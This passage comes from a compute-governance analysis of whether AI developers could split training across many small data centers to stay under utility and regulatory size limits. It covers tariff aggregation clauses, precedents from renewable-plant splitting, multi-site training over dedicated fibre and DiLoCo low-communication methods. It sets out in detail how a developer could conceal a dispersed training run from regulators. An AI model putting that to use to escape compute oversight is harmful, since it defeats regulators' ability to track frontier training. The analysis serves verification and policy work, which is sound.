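A site test can't detect dispersal, because the sites are separate. To detect it, a regulator has to count one company's load across several places, and some utilities have started doing this for financial reasons. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) lists aggregation clauses among the common features of new large-load tariffs, along with minimum payments, collateral and exit fees.

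AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, which took effect in July 2025, combines loads by site and by owner. If several new facilities at one location are each below 25 MW but total more than 25 MW, the tariff covers all of them. AEP Ohio also combines the new loads of affiliated companies and companies with common ownership when it calculates the minimum demand charge, which a customer owes even if it uses little power.

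The ownership test removes a discount that a developer could otherwise get by dividing its load. A customer with a contract for 25 to 75 MW must pay each month for at least 15 MW plus 85% of the capacity above 25 MW. For a larger contract, the minimum is 57.5 MW plus all the capacity above 75 MW, capped at 85% of the total. Two 70 MW contracts therefore have a combined minimum of 106.5 MW (53.25 MW each), while a single 140 MW contract has a minimum of 119 MW. Without the test, a developer that split the example campus into two 70 MW contracts would pay for 12.5 MW less each month, as long as its actual use stayed low.

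This ownership test changes what a customer pays but doesn't seem to widen the group of customers the tariff covers. AEP Ohio excludes data centers below 25 MW, so the tariff probably wouldn't cover a company with 20 MW sites in five towns. The current data center terms in the tariff book, AEP Ohio (2026), are dated August 28, 2026, and some details may have changed since the original version.

An Indiana tariff goes further by adding up a company's load across its sites. In February 2025, state regulators approved terms for Indiana Michigan Power that apply to new or expanded customers with at least 70 MW at one site or, as Utility Dive reported, 150 MW "aggregated across a company". The utility's original proposal, from July 2024, had only the 150 MW threshold, which covered "one or more aggregated premises". Negotiations added the 70 MW threshold for a single site. Amazon, Google and Microsoft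 took part in the settlement, according to the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission. Customers who meet either threshold must sign contracts of at least 12 years and pay for their own planning studies.

Under these terms, a company with three 60 MW sites in Indiana Michigan Power's territory is a large customer because its total is 180 MW, but a company with only two such sites is not. This is better for verification than a site test because a dispersed project can cross the limit even if every site is small. However, the total includes only sites in the utility's territory. Even if every American utility adopted the same terms, a developer could keep a 1,000 MW project outside them by splitting it among seven utilities, with less than 150 MW at each. That would still be considerably harder than finding fourteen sites, because the developer would have to negotiate with each utility and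 many small utilities couldn't supply that much power.

Such clauses are far from universal. Dominion Energy Virginia serves the world's largest cluster of data centers, but the New Mexico survey's summary of the utility's new rate class doesn't mention one. The class covers customers with at least 25 MW of demand and a load factor of at least 75%, meaning their average use is at least three-quarters of their peak. These criteria single out customers that run around the clock, as data centers do, but don't link separate sites.

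An ownership test also needs a definition of ownership. FERC has used 10% of voting stock as a threshold in other areas, according to NRG Energy, a power company that commented on the federal proposal. Under its rules for companies that sell power at market prices, for example, FERC presumes that a holder of less than 10% lacks control unless evidence shows otherwise.

Leasing is a harder problem because the utility's customer may be a landlord that owns the building, while a tenant owns the chips. If two unrelated landlords lease neighboring buildings to one AI company, the loads have no common owner. Epoch AI would still count the buildings as one data center because the same company owns the hardware in both. A tariff could cover this case by requiring customers to name the main tenant as well as the owner, but utilities have little need for that information if the bills are paid.

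Collateral rules sometimes reveal the parent company anyway. AEP Ohio requires a guarantee or collateral worth half the total minimum charges over the contract's life, unless the customer has a strong credit rating and cash of more than ten times that amount. A company created for one site will rarely meet those conditions. If a financial sponsor also signs the contract, AEP Ohio treats the sponsor as part of the customer under the collateral rules. The utility then has the sponsor's name on file and can look for it in other contracts.

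### Growth over time

Google announced a $2 billion data center in Fort Wayne in April 2024, and Indiana Michigan Power connected the site that November. Google was still developing the site when the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026) described it. A regulator that measures such a site only at the first request can miss most of its eventual load.

NRG Energy told FERC it expected some data centers to start below the proposed 20 MW limit and grow well past it while remaining under state rules. It had seen this happen with size limits in programs that let customers choose their electricity supplier. NRG has a commercial interest in the rules because it is redeveloping power plant sites for data centers, and it wanted no size limit at all. It proposed that FERC presume federal rules apply to any load connecting at 230 kV or more. Splitting a load wouldn't by itself avoid a voltage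 test, but smaller loads can often connect at lower voltages.

The result of a size test depends on whether the regulator counts the added megawatts or the new total. In December 2024, The Asia Business Daily's *'AI Core Infrastructure' but... Power Grid Evaluation Holding Back Progress* described a South Korean rule that uses the total. Texas's 2025 Senate Bill 6 also refers to the total at a site, while ERCOT's test for expansions uses the increase. The table applies these and two other rules to invented examples.

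| Rule | What counts toward the limit | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's test for expansions, 75 MW | Megawatts added | 70 MW grows to 140 MW | Below the limit |
| Texas Senate Bill 6, assuming a 75 MW limit | Total at the site | 70 MW grows to 140 MW | Above the limit |
| South Korea, 10 MW | Total after expansion | 8 MW grows to 11 MW | Above the limit |
| AEP Ohio's exemption for existing data centers, 25 MW | Megawatts added to the contract | 60 MW grows to 80 MW | Below the limit |
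| Indiana Michigan Power's 2024 proposal, 150 MW | Expected eventual total | 100 MW, expected to reach 200 MW | Above the limit |

The first row shows an ambiguity in the Texas rules. If the second half of the 140 MW campus arrives three years after the first, the developer could call it a 70 MW expansion, which is too small to count. ERCOT could reply that the site has become a new large load, because ERCOT's definition counts the combined load of every facility there. Senate Bill 6 supports ERCOT's side, since it directs the state's utility commission to write standards for new or expanded connections where "the total load at a single site" would exceed the limit. The law also covers a customer's successor in interest, so selling the project halfway through wouldn't avoid it.

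ERCOT has already closed another gap. Its interim rules counted only the demand a customer expected within two years, so a 140 MW campus that planned to use 70 MW in that time fell outside them. The permanent rules removed the two-year exemption.

South Korea's rule is less open to dispute. An operator that expands needs the grid impact assessment if its new total would be 10 MW or more. That total is easy to check because the utility knows how much power it already supplies to the site. To pass the assessment, the operator must score at least 70 out of 100 points, with 60 available for technical criteria, 20 for nontechnical criteria and 20 for policy. The Asia Business Daily reported that no operator had received notice of passing by early December 2024, about four months into a pilot.

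Counting a site's total load can be harsh on small additions. A 74 MW site in Texas that added 2 MW would need the same kind of study as a new campus. A regulator could exempt small additions but keep a running total of them, so that ten additions of 8 MW counted as 80 MW. AEP Ohio may already do something similar, since the New Mexico survey describes the utility's tariff as covering expansions that exceed 25 MW "in the aggregate". Neither method addresses a developer that expands by opening a second site.

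### The small-power-producer precedent

American regulators have dealt before with power plants split into smaller projects. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 requires utilities to buy power from small renewable plants, at a price based on what they would otherwise have paid. A plant qualifies only if its capacity, combined with that of other facilities at the same site, is no more than 80 MW. Congress left the definition of a site to FERC. A developer planning a 150 MW wind farm therefore had a good reason to present it as two 75 MW farms.

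FERC's original rule, from 1980, counted plants together if they were within one mile of each other, used the same energy source and had the same or affiliated owners. This test was easy to apply with a map and the ownership records. But wind turbines need wide spacing and solar panels can go on almost any flat land, so developers could split a large project into clusters slightly more than a mile apart. Utilities complained for years that some developers were doing this.

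Idaho had a similar dispute over a state limit. Its utilities offered standard published rates to projects of up to 10 average megawatts, a measure of output over time. The Idaho Public Utilities Commission was concerned that developers were dividing large wind farms into pieces of that size, so it cut the limit for wind and solar to 100 kilowatts from December 2010. The new limit made division pointless, but it also took the published rates away from small wind and solar projects that were not part of a larger one.

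In Order No. 872 (2020), FERC replaced its one-mile rule with three distance bands for affiliated plants that use the same energy source. According to NRG Energy, FERC always treats plants within one mile of each other as one site and plants ten miles or more apart as separate sites. Between those distances, it presumes that they are separate, but an opponent can try to prove otherwise.

Order No. 872 lists the kinds of evidence that could do so. Some are physical, such as shared control systems, transformers, land leases or grid connections. Others concern the business, including common financing, shared engineering contracts, and construction by the same company within 12 months. Applicants must also identify affiliated plants of the same type less than ten miles away. Opponents don't have to start a separate case, and pay the fee for one, to object to a plant's own declaration that it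 qualifies.

These changes settled the easy cases at both ends of the range. A federal appeals court upheld the distance rule in 2023 but found that FERC should have done an environmental review of the order. Cases in the middle of the range are still disputed because no single piece of evidence is decisive, and the opponent has to make the case without access to many of the relevant contracts.

There was a separate dispute over how to measure a plant's size. Broadview, a solar project in Montana, had 160 MW of panels, but the equipment that converted their output for the grid could deliver only 80 MW. FERC decided in 2020 that the project was too large to qualify, then reversed itself in 2021, and the dispute went to court. Data centers with their own generators raise the same question. The developer of a campus that uses 140 MW but produces half of it on site might request only 70 MW from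 the grid.

FERC's distance bands would help with some divided data centers. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for nearby buildings is 10 km (about 6.2 miles), which falls in the middle band, where evidence of shared equipment and financing could connect two sites. Two campuses 50 km apart would automatically count as separate, however closely their chips worked together. A regulator would need a test with no maximum distance, like Indiana Michigan Power's, to connect sites that far apart.

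Presumptions of this kind have a solid legal basis. NRG cites court decisions that let federal agencies adopt them if there is a rational connection between the fact proved and the fact presumed. A state or grid operator could, for instance, presume that affiliated data centers within ten miles of each other are one load and let the developer show otherwise. In the middle band, that would reverse FERC's burden of proof and place it on the developer, who holds the contracts. Honest developers with unrelated projects in the same area would have some extra paperwork.

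### Evidence that builders fit projects to limits

The wind and solar disputes make it plausible that data center builders would also size projects to fit a limit, but there is little direct evidence of this. South Korea is the most promising place to look for it. The Asia Business Daily's *If 100km Away from Capital Area, Circuit Fees Increase by 5 Billion*, also from December 2024, suggested that the 10 MW limit could increase demand for small data centers in the Seoul region.

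The incentive was strong. The region had 72.9% of the country's private data centers, and moving a 40 MW site about 100 km away would add 5 billion won a year in communication line fees. A larger site in the region also faced an assessment that nobody had yet passed. However, this was a prediction made early in the pilot, in an article that mostly presented the industry's objections to the rule. The article gives no figures for small data centers built in response, so it is evidence of a motive but doesn't establish that builders acted on it.

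Counting new sites by size could test the prediction. If the limit had no effect, sites of 9 to 10 MW should be roughly as common as sites of 10 to 11 MW. If there were many more sites just below the limit than just above it, that would be good evidence that builders were responding to it, especially if the difference appeared only after the rule began. The same comparison would work at 75 MW in Texas, but ERCOT's monthly chart doesn't show the sizes of individual projects.

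Ohio offers better evidence that developers react to the rules, though not by splitting projects. According to the New Mexico survey, AEP Ohio told state regulators in February 2026 that its queue of 30,000 MW had shrunk to 5,642 MW of signed contracts once customers had to make financial commitments. AEP Ohio called the original queue speculative, and most of the decline probably came from developers dropping weak or duplicate projects. The decline shows that requests depend strongly on what they cost, so it is reasonable to expect some developers to choose a smaller size when that is cheaper.

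The consumer advocates' request for a rule against splitting is weak evidence that customers split loads, because the advocates explain how a customer could do it but give no example of one that did. The aggregation clauses in Ohio and Indiana are also weak evidence, since a utility can include such a clause as a precaution.

Even clear evidence that a developer sized a project below a limit wouldn't show that it was hiding computing. The Idaho wind developers wanted a better price, and a Korean operator that built a 9 MW site might only want to stay near Seoul. A developer that divides a load to avoid a fee or a delay benefits even if the utility knows who owns every piece, and it may well advertise the whole campus to tenants and investors. A developer hiding a training project would also need to keep others from learning that the pieces belong together. There is no evidence of that kind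 of concealment in the Korean, Ohio or Indiana examples. But utilities and consumer advocates care mainly about costs and reliability, so they could have the records of such a project without recognizing it.

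## Training across sites joined by dedicated fibre

Spreading one training run over distant sites would take it outside most of the rules that combine nearby or commonly owned loads. But the sites would have to exchange gradients at every training step, and the public internet is far too slow for that if the model is large. The usual solution is dedicated fibre, optical cable that carries only the company's traffic. Several large companies openly link their data centers this way. Their experience gives a fairly good idea of what dispersal costs with sites of several hundred megawatts, and a rougher idea of what it costs with sites below the size limits.

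### How sites combine their gradients

In multi-site training, each site has a copy of the model and a share of the batch, as each group of chips does in single-building training. The developer sets each site's share in proportion to its computing power, so that the sites finish at about the same time and can then add their gradients together.

The sites could all send their gradients to one central site, but its links would have to carry all the traffic. Epoch AI instead assumes a ring, in which each site exchanges data only with its two neighbors. With four sites, A to D, each site cuts its gradient into four parts. A sends part 1 to B, while B sends part 2 to C, C sends part 3 to D and D sends part 4 to A. Each site adds the part it receives to its own version of that part and passes the sum on. After three rounds, each site has the complete total for one part. Three more rounds carry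 these totals around the ring, and all four sites then make the same adjustment to their copies of the model.

In this basic version, each site in a long ring sends almost twice the gradient's size in data at each step. Epoch AI's version sends data both ways around the ring at once, so each direction carries data equal to about one gradient.

A site contains thousands of chips, and sending each chip's gradient over the long link would be wasteful. NVIDIA describes a three-step method that avoids this. The chips in each data center first combine their gradients, so that each chip holds one part of the local total. Matching chips at different sites then exchange those parts, and finally the chips in each data center share the results among themselves.

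### The time per synchronization

The time this takes has two components, as Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, explain. One is the time to push all the data into the link, and the other is the time the signal spends traveling. Light moves through glass at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which gives a delay of about 5 microseconds per kilometer:

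time per synchronization = (data ÷ bandwidth) + (distance × 5 microseconds per km)

For a model with one trillion parameters, a gradient with 16 bits per entry is 16 terabits, and sending it in a quarter of a second takes 64 terabits per second (Tbps). Signal travel time adds 5 milliseconds between two sites 1,000 km apart, or 24 milliseconds around a 4,800 km ring. To keep the total for the ring at a quarter of a second, the links would need about 71 Tbps.

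By Epoch AI's figures, standard equipment can send about 51 Tbps over one pair of glass strands, so two pairs would be enough for that bandwidth. A 10-gigabit office internet connection would take almost 27 minutes to send the same gradient, or about 50 years over a million steps. Developers with slow links therefore use methods that need far less bandwidth.

More fibre reduces only the first component. To reduce the second, a company needs a shorter route or hollow-core fibre, in which light travels about 50% faster. It can also keep much of the total from delaying training by sending gradients while the chips are still working. The chips calculate gradients from the model's last layer to its first, so the gradients for the last layers are ready to send early.

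Sources disagree on how well this works over long distances. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips, first all in one data center, then split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km apart. The two sites together achieved over 96% of the single site's speed, and utilization fell from 51% to 49%. The round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, about twice what the formula gives, presumably because the cable doesn't run straight and the equipment adds delay.

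Papavasileiou and colleagues, who work for the fibre maker Corning, found a much larger slowdown in a simulation. Training on H100 chips took about 26 times as long at 1,000 km as at 0.3 km, and they concluded that the best distance between two sites is 10 to 100 km. The results probably differ mainly because their simulated sites synchronized separately for every layer of the model. They left bundling several layers' gradients for future work. NVIDIA's engineers designed their software to hide the delay and measured its performance rather than simulating it, so their result deserves more weight. But NVIDIA sells this equipment, and 3,072 chips is a small cluster by today's standards.

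### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt (GW) design is the most detailed public plan for a much larger run. It places 23 sites beside gas power plants with spare capacity in the eastern United States and joins them with 4,800 km of fibre.

The design assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose details Epoch AI knew, had 2 trillion parameters and was trained on just over 30 trillion tokens. Beyond a certain batch size, more text barely improves the gradient, and Epoch AI puts that size at 1.1 billion tokens for this run. With batches of that size, the run takes about 1.8 million steps, so each step has to take about 4.8 seconds for the run to finish in 100 days.

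Epoch AI wanted synchronization to add no more than 5%, or about 250 milliseconds, to the time each training step takes. The gradient is about 1,150 terabits. Links carrying 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second would send it in about 190 milliseconds, and the signal's travel time brings the total to about 220 milliseconds. Over the whole run this adds at most five days, assuming synchronization never overlaps with computing. Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.

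The network would still cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers. The chips would cost a further $150 billion. Burying the cable costs about $53,000 per km, and the roughly 120 fibre pairs and their casing add $6,700 per km; together they come to about $290 million. The switches, about 240 per site, cost another $120 million.

*GeoPipe* (2025), a paper on training across data centers, instead calls dedicated high-bandwidth networks impractical because they are expensive and use bandwidth inefficiently. They are inefficient, since links that send data for 220 milliseconds in every five seconds are idle most of the time. But whether the cost is practical depends on the buyer. A company renting a few thousand chips could not afford $410 million, but that is less than 0.2% of the spending of a company that spends $240 billion.

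Epoch AI's estimate could still be too low. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* quotes the industry analyst Dylan Patel as saying Microsoft had signed more than $10 billion of deals with fibre companies to connect its data centers. That is over twenty times Epoch AI's figure, though the deals may cover many more routes and uses.

### Batch size, reliability and permits

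The batch size is the weakest assumption. Epoch AI extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from research suggesting that the useful batch size grows with the square root of the amount of training text. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used batches of at most 63 million tokens to train its V3 model. If Epoch AI's run were limited to that size, it would need about 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each, and synchronization could lengthen training by as much as 80%. More bandwidth could not reduce this to 5%, because the travel delay alone would be about 9% of each step.

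That is a worst case, since a dataset as large as the design's should allow a much larger batch than V3's. With a batch half the size Epoch AI predicts, synchronization would add at most about 9%. But the prediction goes far beyond current experience. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a study of training at Meta, puts the useful limit on batch size for recent models at tens of millions of tokens.

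The model in Epoch AI's design is a mixture of experts, meaning that only some of its parameters (4 trillion of the 72 trillion) process any given token. This reduces computation, but the sites still have to exchange gradients for all 72 trillion. Li and colleagues compared two ways of dividing such a model between two clusters of chips. The clusters either shared the batch, as in Epoch AI's design, or each held some of the model's layers and passed intermediate results to the other. With 128 experts and a link restricted to a sixteenth of full bandwidth, dividing the layers was 49.4% faster. That may not help a project with many sites, because in the team's simulations of a conventional model, performance fell more with divided layers than with a shared batch as the number of buildings rose.

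Reliability is a problem on any large cluster, dispersed or not. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 100,000-chip cluster at Meta has a failure every 18 minutes. If the whole cluster has to restart each time, recovery takes 10 of those minutes, and useful training fills 44% of the time. The team divided the cluster into groups that each hold a copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts while the others carry on training, which raised useful training time to 80%.

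Epoch AI's design has 3.7 million chips. If failures rose in proportion, one would occur about every 30 seconds, so the run would need this kind of fault tolerance even on a single campus. The method suits dispersed sites fairly well, because Salpekar and colleagues already keep each group inside one building and put different groups in different buildings.

However, long links also lose more data packets. Epoch AI allowed for about one retransmission per synchronization. At Meta, Li and colleagues found that packets were lost more than 20 times as often between regions as within a building. They also simulated training a conventional model with a delay of one millisecond between buildings, roughly the delay over 200 km of fibre. Each step took 7% longer than with a delay of 50 microseconds if no packets were lost, but 30% longer if 0.02% were lost. Part of the problem is the standard recovery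 protocol, which resends everything after the lost packet. Better protocols could reduce the penalty, but the 5% penalty in Epoch AI's design depends on links that lose very few packets.

The $410 million doesn't include permits. Epoch AI acknowledges that arranging them for construction across state lines would be complex, and the plants on its list are spread over nine states. The list is more an illustration than a plan, since these particular plants probably couldn't spare that much power. In two pairs, one in Georgia and one in New Jersey, the plants are about a kilometer apart or less, so under Epoch AI's 10 km rule of thumb the design has at most 21 sites.

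### Dozens of sites below the size limits

Even the smallest site in the design is about four times the 75 MW threshold for a large-load study in Texas. The 1,000 MW project described earlier would need at least 14 sites to stay below 75 MW at each, or 51 to stay below 20 MW. Adding sites would barely increase the delay, because each adds about 28 microseconds of switching and the delay depends far more on the length of the route.

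A smaller project would also train a smaller model. Scaling Epoch AI's design down to a tenth of the power, with the same training time and the same ratio of text to parameters, gives a model of about 23 trillion parameters and steps of about 8.5 seconds. To keep synchronization within 5% of the step time, neighbouring sites would need links of roughly 0.9 Pbps, or 18 fibre pairs.

The capacity of the network ports inside each site is the more serious constraint. Each rack's ports have a combined capacity of 28.8 Tbps, so a site with fewer racks can send less data per second. But every site has to pass on the whole gradient, however few chips it has. The table compares each site's total port capacity with what the links to two neighbors would need.

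| Project | Power per site | Sites | Capacity of the racks' ports | Needed for two links | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | 300 MW or more | 23 | 44 Pbps at the smallest | 12 Pbps | 27% |
| 10 GW | Just under 75 MW | 134 | 11 Pbps | 12 Pbps | 109% |
| 10 GW | Just under 20 MW | 501 | 2.9 Pbps | 12 Pbps | about 400% |
| 1 GW | Just under 75 MW | 14 | 11 Pbps | 1.8 Pbps | 17% |
| 1 GW | Just under 20 MW | 51 | 2.9 Pbps | 1.8 Pbps | 62% |

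The racks also need their ports for traffic within the site, so a 10 GW run wouldn't work on 75 MW sites without changes. One option is to have separate network equipment add the updates together, which Epoch AI expects would halve the load on the racks. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) proposes something similar, in which programmable chips at the edge of the network combine the sites' updates on the way. Moving this work off the racks might make 75 MW sites workable for a 10 GW run, but 20 MW sites would still have only about half the capacity they needed. For the 1,000 MW project, 75 MW sites have plenty of capacity, and even 20 MW sites might have enough.

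The network's cost wouldn't rule out small sites either. At Epoch AI's prices, a 4,800 km ring for the 1,000 MW project would cost about $270 million with 14 sites and $300 million with 51. Most of that would pay for digging, which costs the same per kilometre for 18 fibre pairs as for 120. The network would take up about 3% of the $9 billion construction budget, instead of less than 1%. A shorter ring or leased cable would be cheaper. These figures assume that small data centres cost as much per megawatt as large ones, which is probably optimistic.

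More sites also mean more interruptions. If each site is down 1% of the time and failures are unrelated, all the sites in a 14-site project would be working at once 87% of the time, compared with only 60% for a 51-site project. With 51 sites, a run that stopped whenever any site failed would therefore lose 40% of its time, while one that could continue without the failed sites would lose only about 1% of its computing. A project split across many sites depends heavily on fault-tolerant software.

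On these numbers, a 75 MW limit makes a dispersed 1,000 MW run more expensive and more difficult, but not technically impossible. This is only a calculation, and real tests have been much more limited. NVIDIA used two sites, and most of the experiments by Li and colleagues used two clusters or buildings, so neither shows that dozens of small sites could stay synchronized for months.

### What companies have built

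Google disclosed in 2023 that it had trained the first Gemini model across several data centers. The number of centers and the distances between them are unclear, according to Transformer. Epoch AI believes that Google split the batch for Gemini 2.5 among two to four nearby buildings. It roughly estimates that the training used 20 to 200 MW, with a central value of 40 MW. If the central value is right, training one of the leading models of 2025 took less power in total than the Texas limit for a single site.

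Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building, but used more than 100,000 chips in several buildings for Llama 4. Li and colleagues report that only 11.3% of the network traffic went between buildings. The buildings were fairly close together, and Meta now wants to train across regions that may be more than 200 km apart. For this, its engineers considered only methods that don't change the result of training, so that the research teams wouldn't have to track down side effects.

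Microsoft has linked sites over a much longer distance. In November 2025 it announced that it had connected its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which GeekWire describes as roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* states that the company has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre, some of it new and some bought years earlier. If that figure counts each strand separately, as is common in the industry, Epoch AI's design would need about six times as much.

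The announcement doesn't name a model trained across both sites or say how much the distance reduces efficiency. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) lists several kinds of work for the network, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating artificial text, much of which needs little synchronization. The link is therefore good evidence that Microsoft can move very large amounts of data between the sites, but weaker evidence that it trains single models across them. This kind of dispersal also doesn't hide the power demand from a utility. Epoch AI estimates that the Wisconsin site alone has 369 MW of IT power and expects it to reach 2,263 MW by the second quarter of 2028.

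Smaller companies can now buy a similar service. In October 2026, WhiteFibre began selling access to a cluster of two existing data centers 83 km apart (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). The company didn't have to lay cable between them, because it leases 12 strands of dark fibre, which another firm has laid but isn't using. It advertises a bandwidth of 136 Tbps and a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. At that bandwidth, the gradient of a trillion-parameter model would cross in about 0.12 seconds, or twice that if the 136 Tbps counts both directions together.

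Equipment makers expect more training across linked sites. Shilov (2026) reported in November that Google, Cisco and Marvell were working on networks to join data centers in different regions (*Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*).

### Why companies disperse, and why many prefer one campus

Power is the main reason companies train across several sites. Microsoft said it built its second training site so far from the first because of the availability of land and power, and Li and colleagues give much the same explanation for Meta's plans. In 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to train across several campuses, partly because of permits, regulations and construction times. An earlier study by Epoch AI estimated that a single campus could get 1 to 5 GW by 2030, while a company drawing on several regions could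 get 2 to 45 GW.

At that scale, the grid is better suited to several sites than to one. Even the highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also cites research that found 76 GW of spare capacity across the country for data centers if they cut their use for about 22 hours a year. That capacity is scattered among many places. A dispersed network is also easier to extend, because the company can add another site when the first campus is full.

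Some customers use multiple sites for reasons unrelated to power. WhiteFibre's product lets work continue if one data center fails, and Lagonsin reports that the product is also aimed at banks, hospitals and governments that must keep some of their data in a particular jurisdiction.

Most developers still want the largest single site they can get. OpenAI trains its frontier models on very large clusters such as those at Abilene and Fairwater. Microsoft built its Atlanta data center with two stories to shorten the cables between racks, even while connecting it to another site five states away. The developer Crusoe has designed a 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming that could grow to 10 GW. Transformer infers that spreading computing across sites substantially reduces efficiency, since companies keep pursuing giant sites despite the difficulty of powering them.

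Flexibility may matter as much as speed. Any training method that works across distant sites also works on one campus, but the reverse isn't true. If researchers discover a better method that needs more communication between chips, a company with one large campus can adopt it immediately, while a company with 23 linked sites may not be able to. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to spread training across sites only when they can't get enough power in one place, and then to use sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

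A frontier training run on dozens of sites below 75 MW would not fit that commercial pattern, and today it would be unusual enough to justify questions. That may change if city data centers and telecom buildings with spare power and fibre also join shared clusters, as WhiteFibre suggests they could. If many do, small linked sites will become ordinary, and regulators will have less reason to be suspicious of a fibre link between two of them.

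## Training across sites joined by slow links

Dedicated fibre lets distant sites exchange gradients at every training step. In low-communication training, the sites compress the data they exchange and send it rarely enough that an ordinary commercial connection can carry it. If this works for very large models, a developer could spread a project across several sites without building a special network between them.

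The sites then no longer perform the same calculation as a single data center would, and the model is usually somewhat worse for the same amount of computing. Researchers have measured this drop in quality fairly well for small models and a few sites, but there is very little evidence for large models or dozens of sites.

### The DiLoCo algorithm

Most current methods build on DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described it as a repeated round of five steps:

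1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy for a fixed number of steps, H, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts the parameters it had at the start of the round from the ones it has now. This gives its accumulated change, with one number per parameter.
4. The sites average their accumulated changes.
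5. They use the average to update the model they all started from, and every site begins the next round with the result.

Suppose two sites start a round with a parameter at 2.0. After 100 steps of separate training, one site has moved it to 2.5 and the other to 2.1, an average change of 0.3. The simplest rule, plain averaging, would set the shared parameter to 2.3. DiLoCo instead combines the 0.3 with momentum from earlier rounds, so a parameter that has risen several times in a row moves further. Douillard, Feng and colleagues got much better models this way than with plain averaging.

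Their tests are now mainly of historical interest, because the largest model had only 400 million parameters. Eight copies of a smaller model, synchronized every 500 steps, reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for conventional training with the same amount of computing. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, so lower is better. A year later, *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) repeated the experiment across three countries on two continents and kept the chips busy 90% to 95% of the time.

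### Spreading out the exchange

The trillion-parameter model in the earlier fibre example had a 16-terabit gradient and needed a 64 Tbps link. The accumulated change in DiLoCo has as many entries as the gradient, so it is also 16 terabits. If each step takes 5 seconds and the sites synchronize every 50 steps, they exchange it once every 250 seconds, which reduces the total data sent fiftyfold.

If the sites stop training during each exchange, the exchange has to finish quickly, so the link speed they need falls by less than the number of exchanges. Charles, Teston and colleagues simulated this for a model with 405 billion parameters in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). To keep the chips busy 95% of the time, conventional training needed 324 gigabits per second (Gbps). DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges needed 34 Gbps, about a tenth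 of the bandwidth for a hundredth of the exchanges.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, removed most of the waiting. They divide the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronize the fragments in turn. With two fragments and 100 steps between exchanges, the sites synchronize the first at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. They continue training while the data is in transit, then blend the average into copies that have meanwhile moved on a little. In the trillion-parameter example, the data can then flow steadily for the whole 250 seconds:

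16 terabits ÷ 250 seconds = 64 gigabits per second

Compressing the data 100-fold would reduce this to about 0.64 Gbps. A 10-gigabit office connection could carry that easily.

In the team's own simulations, links of 1 to 5 Gbps were enough to keep the chips busy 95% of the time for models of up to 100 billion parameters, while conventional training needed 100 to 300 Gbps. Larger models didn't need much faster links, because their steps also took longer, which left more time for the exchange. Distance also matters little, because it adds only a few milliseconds to an exchange that can take minutes.

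### Failed and mismatched hardware

Streaming DiLoCo still makes every site wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, April 2026) removes that requirement. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own speed and sends its updates to a central synchronizer that runs on ordinary processors. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer collects it from the learners that are ready, waits briefly for others if there is time, and sends back an average that gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. A learner that fails misses a few rounds, then copies the current state from another learner and rejoins.

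The team tested this with simulated failures. With 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, one fails about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, 88% of the computing capacity still did useful work. In a conventional system, the figure was 58% if the system could drop failed chips and continue, and 27% if it had to stop for repairs.

The method also works with different generations of chips. In one test, the slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and the team added further random variation. Waiting for every learner wasted 16% of the capacity, while the decoupled version wasted almost none and produced a model of similar quality. An investigator therefore can't assume that the sites in a divided project have the same equipment.

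*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. Douillard says existing connections between data centers can generally provide that much bandwidth. This test is the best evidence so far that a large company could train across regions without a dedicated network, though the model was tiny by Google's standards.

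*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* addresses the same weaknesses. It proposes that sites reach only approximate agreement, which makes late or missing updates less disruptive. Its tests used models with up to about a billion parameters.

### The loss from longer gaps

The longer the sites train separately, the further their copies of the model drift apart and the less useful the average becomes. In the 2023 experiments, synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%. Charles and colleagues also found that longer gaps, up to 300 steps, made models worse, but the effect was weaker for larger models.

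Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, used such measurements to estimate how much computing infrequent synchronization wastes. The study, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, puts the loss at about 2% to 10% in the runs it models. For a model of 250 billion parameters that exchanges data every 50 steps instead of every step, the estimated loss is only about 9%.

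### The loss from compression

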